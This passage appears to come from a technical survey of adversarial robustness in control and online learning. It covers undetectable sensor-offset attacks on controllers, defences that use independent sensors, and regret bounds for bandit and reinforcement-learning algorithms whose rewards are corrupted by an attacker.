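An attacker who knows A can choose a(t+1) = Aa(t), which makes this change zero. In the system above, A is 1.2. The attacker starts with an offset of 0.01, which adds 0.01 to one residual, and then increases the offset by 20% per step. After 33 steps the offset is 4.1. The state appears to be near zero, but it is actually near −4.1, outside the range in which the controller can hold it against disturbances of 0.2. Every residual after the first is exactly what it would have been without an attack. A controller that adapts to residuals could even reduce the perturbation magnitude it assumes during this time.

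The attack is easiest in systems that are unstable or drift freely. In the water tank, where A = 1, the attacker can add 0.01 metres to the offset at every step and reach 1 metre after 100 steps, while changing each residual by only 0.01. If A is 0.5, the prediction carries over only half of the offset at each step, so changing each residual by 0.01 can sustain an offset of at most 0.02. Small residuals therefore limit the sensor error in such a system.

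An independent sensor limits how far an attacker can shift the main sensor's reading without being detected. Suppose a second position sensor is accurate to 0.3 metres, the attacker cannot reach it, and the controller raises an alarm if the two readings differ by more than 0.4 metres. Without an alarm, the main sensor can be wrong by at most 0.7 metres. The engineer can therefore set 0.7 metres as the minimum radius around the main reading, however small the residuals are. The controller could instead use a radius of 0.3 metres around the second reading, since the attacker cannot alter it. If the attacker controls at most one of three sensors, the middle reading either comes from a sensor that hasn't been tampered with or lies between the readings of two such sensors. Two satellite receivers that accept the same false signal are not independent.

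### Learning with an unknown amount of corruption

Bandit theory shows more precisely what a learner loses by not knowing how much an attacker will interfere. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options with random rewards, where an attacker changes some of the rewards. The total corruption C is the largest change to any option's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

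Standard algorithms decide early which options to drop, so an attacker who makes the best option look bad at that stage can get it eliminated for good. The corruption needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run several learners in parallel. The fast ones decide early, while the slow ones act on only a small share of rounds. A learner that acts on 1% of rounds receives on average 1% of the corruption, so its conclusions are more reliable. When it eliminates an option, the faster learners drop that option too.

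This method works without knowing C, but its regret grows in proportion to C. The paper proves that some such growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that has the best possible regret when there is no attack. In the original bound, C multiplies the ordinary regret. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved the bound so that C appears only in a separate term added to the ordinary regret.

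Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to systems with states, where the attacker can change both the rewards and the way the system moves. They run several base algorithms, each of which assumes a different total corruption. An algorithm that assumes little corruption learns quickly but fails if the assumption is wrong, while one that assumes a lot is safer but slower. The method compares their results to find out which assumption is adequate. For a finite number of states, its regret over T episodes is roughly

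√T + C,

leaving out logarithms and constants. Some earlier bounds had C² in place of C. With a million episodes and C = 1,000, the new expression gives 2,000, while the old one gives about a million and so guarantees nothing. If the corruption continues at a steady rate, C grows with T, and the average loss per episode no longer tends to zero.

The result depends on when the attacker acts. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker decides before the learner makes its current choice. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker see that choice first. In that setting, if the total corruption C is unknown, any algorithm that is nearly optimal without corruption can suffer regret proportional to the number of rounds once C reaches about the square root of that number. For a million rounds, that is a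 C of about 1,000.

For example, suppose a learner can choose option 1, which always earns 0.5, or option 2, which always earns either 0.25 or 0.75, but it does not know which. If an algorithm's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds when option 2 earns 0.25, it can try option 2 at most 4,000 times, because each try loses 0.25 relative to option 1. Now suppose option 2 really earns 0.75, but the attacker lowers its reward to 0.25 whenever the learner tries it. The learner sees the same rewards as in the first case, so it stays with option 1 and loses about 249,000. The attacker has lowered rewards by a total of at most 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000, twice the limit on regret without corruption. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves a general result with the same ratio for a related search problem. If the attacker had to act before a randomized choice, it could hide option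 2 only by lowering its reward on every round, for a total reduction of 500,000.

The learner can make this attack require more perturbation by trying apparently bad options more often, but its regret is then higher when nobody attacks. He et al. note that an algorithm with a regret of about K^0.75 over K rounds might withstand larger attacks. Over a million rounds, that is a regret of about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm whose regret is about K^0.5.

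If the attacker sees the action, *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that a learner cannot in general do as well without knowing C as with it, but that a known upper limit on C is enough for a guarantee based on that limit. The penalty for not knowing C can be milder in other settings. For a pricing problem, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that no algorithm without knowledge of C can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The part of the regret that does not depend on C must grow at least as fast as log² T, even if the attacker fixes the whole attack in advance.

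If individual corruptions can be arbitrarily large, the learner must at least know a limit on how often they occur. *CRIMED* (2023) proves that logarithmic regret is impossible unless the learner knows an upper bound on the corrupted share of rewards and that bound is below one half.

An attacker can also exploit the way a learner weights its data. EXP3 divides each return by the probability of running the policy that produced it, so a return that is falsely raised by 1 adds an extra 100 to the running total of a policy run 1% of the time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an attacker who corrupts the return only when the learner makes such a rare choice. The learner in that paper is given C in advance.

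### False rewards and false measurements

These results mostly concern attacks on the rewards reported to the learner. Wei and colleagues and He and colleagues measure regret using the true rewards, so a false reward does harm only by misleading later choices. Lykouris and colleagues instead treat the altered reward as the one the learner actually receives. In all three cases, the learner knows which state it is in, even when Wei and colleagues let the attacker change how the system moves, as a disturbance does.

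A false measurement does harm immediately, because the policy chooses its action for the wrong state. It can also make different states look identical, which leads to the hardness result for PROTECTED. The bound of √T + C therefore does not apply to attacks on sensors. Choosing among prepared policies by reward still works if the rewards are true, but many robots calculate their reward from the same measurements that guide their actions. If a false reading hides a pedestrian, a reward based on the measured distance to people stays high. A separate contact switch would at least register the collision.
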